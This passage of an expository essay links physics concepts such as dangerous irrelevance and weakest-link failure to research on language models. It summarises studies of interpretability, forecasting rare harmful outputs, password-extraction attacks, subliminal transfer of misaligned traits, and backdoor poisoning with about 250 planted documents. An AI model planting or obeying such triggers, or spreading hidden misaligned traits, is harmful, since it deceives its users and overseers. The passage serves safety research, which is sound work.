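Without the second test, any important variable that someone omitted would count. Temperature, for example, determines whether a magnet is magnetized, but it is a relevant variable, not a dangerously irrelevant one. The quantity that shrinks depends on the mechanism. A dangerously irrelevant coupling falls as a power of the scale. One flaw's share of the average falls as one over the number of parts, and the relative size of a typical fluctuation falls as one over the square root of that number. In chaos, the initial error only has to be too small for the description to resolve.

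The third test rules out proxies. Griffith passed it by cutting cracks of known length into his glass. Bandak and colleagues passed it by switching off the thermal noise in their model, after which every run came out the same. Taylor's remark about viscosity is a reason to remove the detail completely as well as to vary it. Following Freeborn, one should also decide before the experiment which changes ought to make no difference.

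A dangerously irrelevant variable is identified by a divergence as the variable goes to zero or, in the clock models, by order that stays fully locked however weak the anisotropy is. Many small terms matter without causing a divergence. For example, Eyink and Goldenfeld discuss a standard predator-prey model in which both populations settle to constant numbers. If one counts whole animals instead of densities, chance births and deaths keep the populations cycling forever. These cycles shrink smoothly relative to the populations as the populations grow, so nothing diverges.

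A sign of weakest-link failure is that strength follows an extreme-value law as size changes. One test for this is the fourth-power rule that Manzato and colleagues applied to fuse networks. A fall in strength with size is not enough evidence, because Bažant's concrete beams would show one even without randomness. An extreme-value law can also have another origin. Below a Reynolds number of about 2,000, patches of turbulence in a pipe die out after a time that grows as the exponential of an exponential of the Reynolds number. Extreme-value theory explains this if a patch dies when even its strongest fluctuation is too weak to sustain it. Eyink and Goldenfeld report that a model of competing flows inside the patch gives the same law without that argument.

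A claim of nucleation needs two kinds of evidence. First, waiting times should follow an exponential distribution, so their standard deviation should equal their mean, which a hundred measured waits can check to within about 10 per cent. This is not enough on its own, because waiting times for radioactive decay are also exponential. Second, there must be a critical size below which seeds usually vanish and above which they usually grow.

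In a chaotic system, the difference between two nearly identical starting states grows exponentially, then levels off at the typical difference between two random states. Exponential growth indicates chaos only if it continues along typical trajectories. Two marbles released on either side of a ridge also move apart exponentially at first, but each then comes to rest in its own valley and is easy to predict from then on. The evidence for a finite prediction horizon of Lorenz's kind is that the horizon stops getting longer as the initial difference shrinks.

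## Small components of networks that affect behaviour

A trained neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers, called activations, and multiplies them by a matrix of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to produce the next layer's activations. In a language model, which predicts the next word or word fragment (token) of a text, a layer can hold thousands of activations for every token. Researchers who want a shorter description usually keep only the largest parts of a layer. Some keep the directions along which the activations vary most over many inputs. Others keep the largest singular values of each weight matrix, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. Still others train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the activations as a sum of a few features from a long list, and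 ignore what the features fail to reproduce.

A low-ranking component is small in one network under one ranking, which is a weaker property than irrelevance. It is dangerously irrelevant in Fisher's sense only if it shrinks as some scale changes and an outcome still depends on it in the limit.

### A bound on the discarded part

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose using renormalization to guide interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. They want separation of scales, meaning that fine details can vary within some range without materially changing the coarse behaviour. The strict form is a bound requiring that, once the coarse description is fixed, no perturbation confined to the discarded directions changes a chosen observable by more than a stated amount ε. This is a quantitative version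 of Woodward's conditional irrelevance. If the observable were a measure of deception, for example, the bound would limit how much deception could come from the parts that nobody examines.

They consider a weaker, probabilistic version more achievable, in which the discarded parts probably have little influence. The difference matters a great deal for safety because the weaker version allows rare exceptions.

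A coarse-graining can fail this standard, and Greenspan and colleagues list four possible reasons:

- It ranks the components along the wrong scale.
- It puts the cutoff in the wrong place.
- Its measure of importance doesn't match the detail that the computation needs.
- It has discarded a "dangerously irrelevant feature".

In all four cases, deleting something small changes the network's behaviour. An experiment that only deletes components therefore cannot establish the fourth, which also requires evidence about a limit. Moving the cutoff or ranking the components differently should fix the first three.

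A single network cannot provide good evidence that a component is dangerously irrelevant. With the usual building blocks, a network's output for a given input changes continuously as some of its weights are reduced to zero, so nothing diverges or jumps. A finite magnet behaves in the same way, and the singularity appears only as the magnet grows. A component might, however, account for 1 per cent of the variance of the activations in a small network, 0.1 per cent in a network ten times larger and 0.01 per cent in one a hundred times larger. If deleting it lowered accuracy by 5 points in all three, that would be good evidence of dangerous irrelevance. If the loss of accuracy shrank along with the component's share of the variance, the component would be an ordinary irrelevant variable.

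Greenspan and colleagues give no measured example of a dangerously irrelevant feature. They do not claim that networks are renormalizable in the strict sense of field theory, and expect "a rich analogy rather than a strict correspondence". Their candidates for the scale of a language model include the length of text over which a property persists and the size of the eigenvalues of a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of inputs. They do not say which of these, if any, a network uses.

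### A renormalization group for learning curves

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, carry out an RG calculation for a restricted class of networks. They note that machine learning lacks a precise notion of scale, so they take one from the kernel.

The starting point is a network with infinitely wide layers, trained by noisy gradient descent on squared error, with a penalty on large weights. Such a network is a Gaussian process, which means that its answers to any set of inputs jointly follow a bell curve. Its kernel gives the covariance between the answers to any two inputs before training. One can split the kernel into modes, independent patterns of answers across all inputs, and the variance λ of a mode before training determines how easily the network learns it. For many real data sets the variance falls as a power of the mode's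 rank k:

λ = k^(−(1+α)).

After training on P examples, the network has on average learned a fraction λ/(λ + κ/P) of the target's component in that mode, where κ is the strength of the training noise. With α = 0.2, κ = 3.98 and P = 1,000, which are values from their simulations, the network learns 94 per cent of mode 10, 50 per cent of mode 100 and 6 per cent of mode 1,000. The threshold at which it learns half of a mode is

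k_P = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α)),

or 100 here. With half the data it would be 56.

The rank k corresponds to inverse length in a magnet, so the modes of highest rank are the finest detail. An RG step sums over the modes between Λ/ℓ and Λ, where Λ is the highest rank and ℓ is a factor greater than 1. It then multiplies the remaining ranks by ℓ so that they fill the original range. The ratio P/κ grows as ℓ^(1+α) under this step, so it is relevant. The procedure stops when it has removed all the modes above the threshold, which the network cannot learn.

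#### The quartic term

Real networks have finite width, and many use a loss other than squared error. Both add terms to the Gaussian theory. Peraza Coppola and colleagues study one with strength U that is proportional to the square of the total squared error over all modes. It is a fourth-power term, like u m⁴ in Landau's theory.

In a magnet, u has a single exponent y, but U has a range of exponents because the quartic term contains two sums over modes, and in each sum a mode appears twice. In corrections to the Gaussian theory, such a pair contributes one more factor of ℓ when its two members take their average values than when they fluctuate together. The correction of order n therefore grows with an exponent between n(γ − 1) and nγ, where γ is the exponent that rescaling alone would give. Peraza Coppola and colleagues call the range from γ − 1 to γ a scaling interval. A term is strictly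 relevant if the whole interval is positive and strictly irrelevant if the whole interval is negative.

γ equals 2β, where the square of the target's component in mode k falls as k^(−(1+β)). In the simplest case, β = 1 + α, so α = 0.2 gives γ = 2.4 and an interval from 1.4 to 2.4. Each doubling of ℓ then multiplies the effect of U by between 2.6 and 5.3. Peraza Coppola and colleagues argue that every such term is relevant unless it contains explicit negative powers of k. U is therefore relevant in the direction of coarser modes, so it cannot be dangerously irrelevant there.

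#### More data

The opposite happens as the amount of data grows. The threshold k_P moves up, the flow stops earlier, and U grows less. In the simplest case, the strength of the quartic term at the threshold falls as 1/P. Two networks with different values of U therefore become more alike, and both approach the Gaussian process, which is the fixed point in this direction.

Along this scale U is irrelevant but harmless, because setting it to zero leaves a finite loss with the correct power of P, and the leading corrections are proportional to U. The loss has the ordinary factor A + Bz, without a negative power of z. For targets with β below zero the Gaussian fixed point is unstable, so there too U is not irrelevant.

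The corrections can nevertheless shrink slowly as the amount of data, P, grows. For α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, the slowest part of the loss falls as P^(−1/6) and the slowest correction as P^(−1/3). The correction relative to the loss therefore falls only as P^(−1/6), so reducing it tenfold takes a million times more data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues warn that the departures from the Gaussian theory may be significant at any realistic amount of data.

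They also tested whether one can compensate for discarding modes. In a simulation with 500 examples, the average errors were larger than with 1,000 examples and the same settings. But changing κ and U to the values that the RG equations gave for the smaller system compensated for the discarded modes, and its errors then matched those of the larger system in all the modes that the two shared. Greenspan and colleagues describe an earlier calculation by Howard and others in which removing the unlearnable modes of a Gaussian process changes only κ.

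These results apply to weak departures from a Gaussian process under strong regularization, where the theory predicts the same error on training data and new data. The simulations used artificial targets. The calculation shows that a network can have a well-defined renormalization group (RG), but it does not identify which components of a large language model are irrelevant, because such models lie well outside these conditions.

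### Small singular values

In the experiments on language models, researchers delete components and record what happens. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) studies the weight matrices of BERT and Pythia, two older and fairly small language models, and of the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. It compares the matrices' singular values with the range that random matrix theory predicts for a matrix of random numbers. A network's weights start out random, so a singular value outside this range suggests that training put it there.

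Several matrices had singular values above the random range, as researchers expected, but some also had values below it. The directions for these small values matched patterns in the data. In one BERT matrix, the overlap between such a direction and the best-matching pattern of variation in the 768 activations exceeded 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. The best match for a random direction would be about 0.1.

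They then sorted the singular values of each matrix in Pythia into ten equal groups, set one group at a time to zero, and measured the model's perplexity, which is how uncertain it is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity most in every type of matrix. But in the matrices that expand and contract the activations between layers, removing the smallest tenth raised it more than removing groups from the middle.

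#### Before and after fine-tuning

One earlier study found that removing small singular values improved a model, while another found that they were essential. Staats and colleagues traced the disagreement to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular task. They fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the scatter of five runs, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. The 2025 conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter* states that after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential tenth.

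Staats and colleagues infer that small singular values become important only through fine-tuning, and suggest that deleting them from a model after safety training could undo that training. The BERT experiment does not quite establish the first claim, because only a model that loses components before fine-tuning has a chance to relearn what they did. Pythia had not been fine-tuned, yet some of its smallest singular values mattered. The warning about safety training is reasonable but still a conjecture, since the tests measured perplexity and yes-or-no answers rather than safety.

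#### Whether this is dangerous irrelevance

Staats and colleagues state their coarse-graining clearly, and deleting one group of singular values while leaving the others alone is the right kind of intervention. However, they ranked the singular values only once in each model, so they did not measure whether the small ones shrink along any scale. In Pythia, the overlap between the data and the directions with the smallest singular values even grew during the later stages of training, the opposite of what we would expect from a disappearing component.

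The smallest singular values are also larger than their rank suggests. For the untrained matrix that expands BERT's 768 activations to 3,072, random matrix theory predicts singular values between 0.5 and 1.5 times a typical value, so the smallest is a third of the largest. Training pushed some below this range, but not to zero. A direction's contribution to the output is its singular value multiplied by the size of the activations along it. A singular value of 0.3 with an activation of 10 contributes 3, whereas a singular value of 2 with an activation of 1 contributes 2. Ranking by singular value alone would discard the first and keep the second. So the likely fault is the measure of importance, the third on Greenspan's list.

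Many small components can also add up. *SMoA* (2026), which introduces a fine-tuning method, cites Staats and colleagues to dispute the assumption that the smaller singular values of a matrix are noise. It uses a theorem that the squared error from keeping only the largest singular values is the sum of the squares of the rest. If a matrix has 1,000 singular values that fall as one over the square root of their rank, the 101st is about a tenth of the largest, but the 900 values after the top 100 together account for 31 per cent of the sum of squares.

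A further experiment by Staats and colleagues shows that whether small components can be discarded depends on the variables used to describe the network. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, in the ordinary way and in the "lazy" way, in which the weights barely move from their random starting values. The ordinary network reached 53 per cent accuracy and lost almost none of it when they removed the smallest fifth of the singular values of the weights. The lazy network reached 44 per cent and lost much of its accuracy after the same removal. The Gaussian theory of Peraza Coppola and colleagues applies to lazy training. In that regime, discarding high-ranking kernel modes works well, but discarding small singular values of the weights works badly, because later layers depend on details spread across an almost random matrix.

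#### Shortcuts in the tail

Removing small singular values can have little effect on one measure of a network's behaviour and a large effect on another. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) removes them from the change that fine-tuning makes to each weight matrix, rather than from the matrix itself. Fine-tuned classifiers often learn shortcuts, such as treating any comment that mentions a certain group of people as abusive. The study kept only the largest singular values of the change in three models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, on four classification tasks. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points, while the performance gap caused by the shortcut shrank on every task, by up to a factor of five on CivilComments, a collection of online comments.

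The tail of the change is therefore nearly irrelevant to average accuracy but is the main cause of the gap between groups. This doesn't contradict the loss of accuracy in BERT, because a matrix and its change can have different small directions. The tail resembles u in the magnet in that its importance depends on the observable, but nobody has shown that the tail shrinks as models grow while the shortcut persists.

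### Neurons that act through normalization

Some neurons look unimportant because of how researchers measure importance. A language model's output matrix turns its last activations into one score per token, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. One common way to judge a neuron is to multiply its output by this matrix and see which scores it raises. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines neurons that have large weights but barely change the scores by this measure, because they write into directions that the matrix maps to almost zero. The team found them in several models with up to 7 billion parameters.

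These neurons act through normalization, a step just before the output matrix that divides the activations by their overall size. Let v be the length of the part of the activations that the output matrix reads, and n the length of the part that it ignores. Normalization multiplies every score by a factor proportional to

1/√(v² + n²).

If n grows from zero to equal v, all the scores are multiplied by 0.71. If the best token led the second best by 4, its lead falls to 2.8, and the odds between them fall from 55:1 to 17:1. The order of the tokens doesn't change, but the model is less confident.

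To test this, Stolfo and colleagues deleted such a neuron. The model's confidence changed, but most of the change disappeared when they held the normalization factor fixed. Tighidet and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Context Copying Modulation* that the same neurons suppress the copying of information from the prompt, and that deleting them changes the text a model generates.

The intervention is strong evidence that the ignored directions matter, but they are not dangerously irrelevant. The output matrix's response to them is small, and setting it exactly to zero would not change the argument, because the directions act through n, which is large. As n shrinks, its effect fades smoothly, and when n is a tenth of v the scores shrink by only 0.5 per cent. The description omits n because the ranking counts only one of the two paths from the neuron to the answer, and adding n corrects it.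 In this last step, n is not needed to identify the most likely next token.

### Subliminal learning

Developers can also coarse-grain a network's training data, by judging each text by its meaning and removing those with an undesirable one. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can fail. The researchers instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. A filter kept only plain number sequences. They then fine-tuned a student, another copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of these sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60 per cent of its answers, compared with 12 per cent before the training. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

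Harmful traits passed on in the same way. One teacher was trained on insecure computer code and became broadly misaligned, giving harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions. The filter for its numbers also removed any with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Its student gave misaligned answers to about 10 per cent of a set of open questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for the control models.

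The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, the models from which fine-tuning starts. A short calculation explains why. If the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount Δ, their outputs on any input differ by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. A training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's moves the student's weights by a multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap of this step with Δ is a multiple of |JΔ|², which can't be negative. So whatever the input is about, the student moves towards the teacher or at right angles to the difference, never away from it. If the two start from different weights, they don't share the same J, and the overlap can have either sign.

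Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small training step, though real fine-tuning takes many. They also found supporting evidence in a small image classifier. A student trained on images of random noise to copy only some extra outputs of its teacher, unrelated to digits, learned to recognize more than half of a set of handwritten digits. Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that most of the effect in language models comes from a few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. Ignoring those tokens in training mostly prevented the transfer, as did small changes such as rephrasing the prompts.

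Two of the tests have clear answers here. The coarse-graining replaces each text by its meaning, and comparing the two kinds of teacher changes the discarded detail while holding the meaning roughly fixed. But the detail does not shrink with scale. Suppose that each example pushes the student's weights towards the teacher's by 1 per cent of the random scatter between examples. The total push grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the total scatter grows only as the square root of that number, so the two are equal after 10,000 examples and the push is larger after that. The mean, a relevant variable, grows in the same way in the central limit theorem.

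On this reading, the trait is a relevant variable that a filter based on meaning cannot detect. Making the filter stricter by moving its cutoff would probably not remove the trait. The missing variable is whether teacher and student share a base model. A developer who knows this can avoid the known form of the effect by generating the data with an unrelated model.

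## Rare inputs and single points of failure in networks

Small singular values and normalization neurons act on almost every input, but a network can also have a weakness that appears on only one input in a million and still makes its deployment fail. Developers usually test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while the public sends a popular model billions a day. The average test score is a poor guide to the worst answer among those billions, just as a bar's stiffness is a poor guide to its breaking load.

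### Queries as pieces of material

If a single bad answer counts as failure, a deployment resembles a brittle part. Each query corresponds to a small piece of material, and the number of queries to the size of the part. A crack's length corresponds to a query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model produces a specified behaviour in one sampled answer to that query. Models pick each token partly at random, so a model can refuse a request 999 times and give a harmful answer once.

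Suppose every query has an elicitation probability of one in a million. The probability of at least one bad answer to a million independent queries is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63.

Such a deployment produces one bad answer on average, but has a 37 per cent chance of producing none. A test of 1,000 queries would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of catching the behaviour.

This calculation needs only the average elicitation probability. A second model, in which one query in a million always elicits the behaviour and the others never do, has the same average and so the same 63 per cent risk over a million random queries. The two models differ in their largest elicitation probability, which is 1 for the second. Anyone who learns that model's bad query can elicit the behaviour at will, and no amount of testing on other queries would reveal the bad one.

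### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the largest elicitation probability in a deployment from a much smaller test. They measure the elicitation probability p of each test query instead of recording whether one answer was harmful. Even a test without any harmful answers then provides information, as the crack lengths in an unbroken bar do. The method has four steps:

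1. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate for each the fraction of queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that fraction against the score.
4. Extend the line to a fraction of 1/n to find the score that about one query in n exceeds.

Extreme-value statistics suggests the straight line, because the tails of many distributions approach this form. The double logarithm can be understood through a query's resistance, −log p, which is zero if the query always elicits the behaviour and grows as p shrinks. A line with slope −m means that the fraction of queries with a resistance below s is proportional to s^m. For rare failures this is Weibull's law with modulus m, so the lowest resistance among n queries falls as n^(−1/m), just as a material's strength falls with its volume.

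For example, suppose that the worst query in 100 has p = 10⁻¹² and the worst in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁹. The resistance has fallen by a quarter, which corresponds to m = 8. The line then predicts p = 1 in 5.6 million for the worst of 10,000 queries, 1 in 115,000 for the worst of 100,000, and 1 in 6,300 for the worst of a million.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single calculation per query. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for two Claude models and the versions of these models before assistant training. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which amounts to assuming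 that resistance is log-normally distributed.

The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Straight-line fit | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Largest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Fraction of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Probability of at least one harmful answer (test of 1,000) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

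The log-normal fit does worse because typical queries, which make up most of the data, determine its tail. It underestimated the largest elicitation probability 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the straight-line fit. Underestimates are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

The straight line came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, and in 72 per cent of forecasts over all settings. If the 72 per cent and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 per cent missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is therefore usually good but sometimes very wrong, and a developer with one test set cannot easily tell whether a particular forecast is good.

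The probability of one fixed sentence also only approximates the probability of useful instructions in any wording. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per query and checked them for a key word. Their forecasts were still accurate, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also forecast how often a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, would lead it to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The error was 1.05 orders of magnitude, compared with 4.10 for the log-normal fit.

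Researchers had to test whether distant cracks in a solid interact. Separate conversations with a model hardly interact, because answering one query does not change the model's weights, so the weakest-link assumption holds almost by construction. The experiments test the shape of the tail, and many, though not all, of the measured tails were close to straight.

### Why a forecast can miss

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analysed the errors of this method. The ten highest scores vary by chance from one test set to the next, which tends to make the forecast slightly too high. Curvature is another source of error, and the forecast is too low if high scores are more common than the line implies.

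The most serious error arises when the deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test lacks. Suppose that a chat model reliably refuses harmful requests, but one prompt in a hundred million usually gets it to comply. A test of a million prompts has a 1 per cent chance of containing such a prompt, while a deployment of ten billion contains about a hundred. The line through the test scores describes only the ordinary prompts, just as tests on sound titanium could not have predicted the strength of a disc with a speck of hard alpha.

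Schwarzer and Niekum checked the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat collection. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. The test used only one data set and one crude measure of harm, but eleven errors in the same direction are unlikely to be noise.

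Making a model safer does not necessarily make its worst failure easier to forecast. Suppose the line predicts a top score of 5, but the true top score is 8 because it comes from a rare kind of input. If safety training halves every score, the prediction falls to 2.5 and the true top score to 4. The prediction is still too low by the same ratio, because multiplying every score by the same factor does not change the shape of the tail.

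They therefore trained the model itself to have a predictable tail. At each step they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, made the forecast, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error. But a model could also become more predictable by becoming worse, and when they trained without a safeguard, the highest probability of a harmful output rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. So they let a score influence training only when that would lower the score.

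In one experiment, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters was instructed never to reveal a password. Of the prompts that tried to extract it, 0.32 per cent came from an automated attack, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these and a deployment set of 891 usually contained some. Training for predictability reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, while ordinary safety training and a statistical correction of the forecast each reduced it by a factor of less than 6. The highest probability of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

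In a second experiment, in which a program had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, the factor was 14. Ordinary training for better performance did about as well, with a factor of 15. Schwarzer and Niekum trained language models of up to 8 billion parameters and scored them only on the first token of the reply. A model could therefore lower its score by leaking the password later in its answer. To check for this, they sampled 8,064 longer answers from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 answers and the trained version in none.

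### Rare answers and unusual prompts

A harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears about once in 10,000 samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 samples from each of five safety-trained models for each of 313 plainly harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 random samples, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

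Another model judged which answers were harmful. At this scale, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63 per cent of the requests, even if the tested model gave no harmful answers. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least on that model's answers.

To avoid taking so many samples, Angell and colleagues altered the model's activations to make harmful answers common. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model answers harmfully half the time, and each such answer is 5,000 times less likely under the original, the estimate for the original is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Simulations of rare crystal nuclei use the same kind of correction. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to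 match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples.

The more efficient estimates made it possible to study how much the wording of a request matters. A model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. One request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had about a 1 in a million chance of getting a harmful answer from the model Phi-4, but one rewording of it had a 19 per cent chance. Testing a single wording therefore gives a poor estimate of the risk from everyone who might ask the same thing.

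Angell and colleagues also used 30 per cent of the reworded requests to predict the worst elicitation probability among the other 70 per cent, and the prediction was reliable. This is a fairly easy test, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times the size of the test set and a random split would usually put rewordings of the same request in both.

These methods need access to a model's weights or probabilities. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needed only its answers. They studied two wasteful behaviours: answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that consist almost entirely of repetition. Their method turns random numbers into prompts using a small open model's vocabulary. They kept the tenth of the prompts with the worst answers, made small random changes to them to find more prompts with answers at least as bad,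 and repeated the selection. If each of three rounds keeps a tenth of the prompts, and a third of the final prompts show the behaviour, its probability is 0.1³ × 0.33, or about 1 in 3,000.

With 3,700 prompts, Eshra and colleagues estimated the probability of an overlong answer from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting to be 0.03 per cent. For GPT-5.4 at its highest setting it was 1.3 per cent, and among open models it ranged from 0.4 per cent for Qwen3-14B to 100 per cent for Phi-4-reasoning. These prompts are unlike ordinary questions, and a safety filter blocked 73 per cent of the initial ones sent to Sonnet. Using a different small model to generate the prompts changed the results by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nemotron model, the probability fell from 55 to 0.9 per cent. Because these probabilities, like measured strengths, depend on the type of test, they are presented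 as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as failure rates in use.

### Related queries, changing users and attackers

All of these forecasts rest on assumptions about who sends the queries. The 63 per cent in the base case assumes that the queries are independent. Suppose instead that a million queries consist of 1,000 templates that companies have built into their products, each used 1,000 times, and that one template in a million always elicits the behaviour. The chance of any failure is then only 0.1 per cent, but a failing template produces 1,000 bad answers, so the expected number of bad answers is still one. Copies of a model are also less independent than fan discs, which have different flaws. All copies of a model have the same weights, so an input that elicits the behaviour from one copy elicits it from the rest.

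The forecasts also rely on the test queries coming from the same distribution as the deployment queries. Deployment queries shift as the users change and as people try new things with more capable models. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts from only the mildest kind of attack and the deployment prompts from the other kinds, the squared forecast error of the untrained model rose from 3.1 to 13.8. A developer can reduce this problem by testing on recent real queries, but those queries cannot include uses that nobody has thought of yet.

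Attackers invalidate the statistics further because they don't choose queries at random. Random queries take a million tries on average to hit a weakness that affects one query in a million, but an attacker learns from each attempt and can start from wordings that nearly worked. Repetition alone also helps, since a query that elicits the behaviour 1 per cent of the time has a 95 per cent chance of eliciting it at least once in 300 tries.

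When someone is searching for a weak input, the risk depends mainly on whether one exists and how much effort it takes to find, not on the number of ordinary queries. A forecast that assumes random queries is then too optimistic, and Jones and colleagues point out that they did not study attackers who adapt. Tests by hired attackers can replace the forecast, but like a proof test, they are reassuring only if they are more severe than what the model will face in use.

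Forecasting can still help plan such tests. Jones and colleagues considered a tester who can generate many attacks with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. Their forecast identified the better option 63 per cent of the time, while always choosing the option that was more often better was right 54 per cent of the time. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79 per cent of the time.

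### Poisoned documents

An attacker can also plant a weak input during training by adding documents to the training data that teach a model to behave badly whenever a trigger phrase appears. This is called a backdoor attack. Since developers train models on text from the public web, an attacker can attempt this by publishing such documents online. Researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

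Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack worked at every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

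The experiment meets most of the requirements for a counterpart. The coarse description is the share of each kind of document in the training data. The poisoned share shrinks as the data grow, and changing only the number of poisoned documents changes the outcome. It even looks like dangerous irrelevance, because the effect stays the same as the poisoned share approaches zero but is absent when the share is exactly zero.

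But this apparent singularity comes from measuring the poisoned documents as a share of the training data. Their number does not shrink, so nothing diverges if one uses the count instead. A Griffith crack is a closer analogy, because a 1-millimetre crack weakens a large plate as much as a small one, though it takes up a much smaller fraction of the large plate. The poison probably resists dilution because the trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, so clean text rarely contradicts them.

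The required number of documents was between 100 and 250 at every model size tested, so it rose by at most a factor of 2.5 while the training data grew about 20-fold. If it kept growing at that maximum rate, a model trained on a hundred times more data than the largest one would need about 1,000 documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a trigger made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples determined success even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor they planted in an existing model, but they did not test whether backdoors from early training survive later safety training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a backdoor for agents succeeded more often as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but nobody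 has tested this at the size of the leading models.

Neither ordinary tests nor the straight-line forecast would reveal such a backdoor, because random queries almost never contain the trigger.

### Single critical weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that setting a single weight to zero could destroy a model's ability to generate text, raising its perplexity by three orders of magnitude.

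Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment. Zeroing the critical weights multiplied the perplexity of OLMo-1B by 3,663 and that of OLMo-7B by 4,400. The effect appeared in all five models for which Yu and colleagues had listed the weights. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest activation spikes for each of 1,000 different texts, so the weak points do not depend on the particular input. In five other models, zeroing the largest weights had no measurable effect. These models may have no critical weights, or theirs may not be among the largest.

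This is a single point of failure, but the network is not a weakest-link system, because many of its parts are dispensable. Subramanian and colleagues cite a finding that one can remove 30 to 50 per cent of a language model's weights without retraining. Most of the weights are like the parallel fibres of a rope, while a few are like the fan disc that all three of the DC-10's hydraulic systems depended on. The weakest-link model also predicts that larger networks are more fragile, but comparing two models of different sizes is not enough to show that.

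Weights also don't wear out in use. A random memory error in a model with 1.28 billion weights has a 7 in a billion chance of hitting one of the nine. The danger comes from deliberate changes, such as deleting weights or storing them less precisely to save memory. An engineer who judged a compression method by the average change per weight could miss the damage. The same concern applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identifies a very small number of experts that are pivotal to the network's computation.

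### Errors in long tasks

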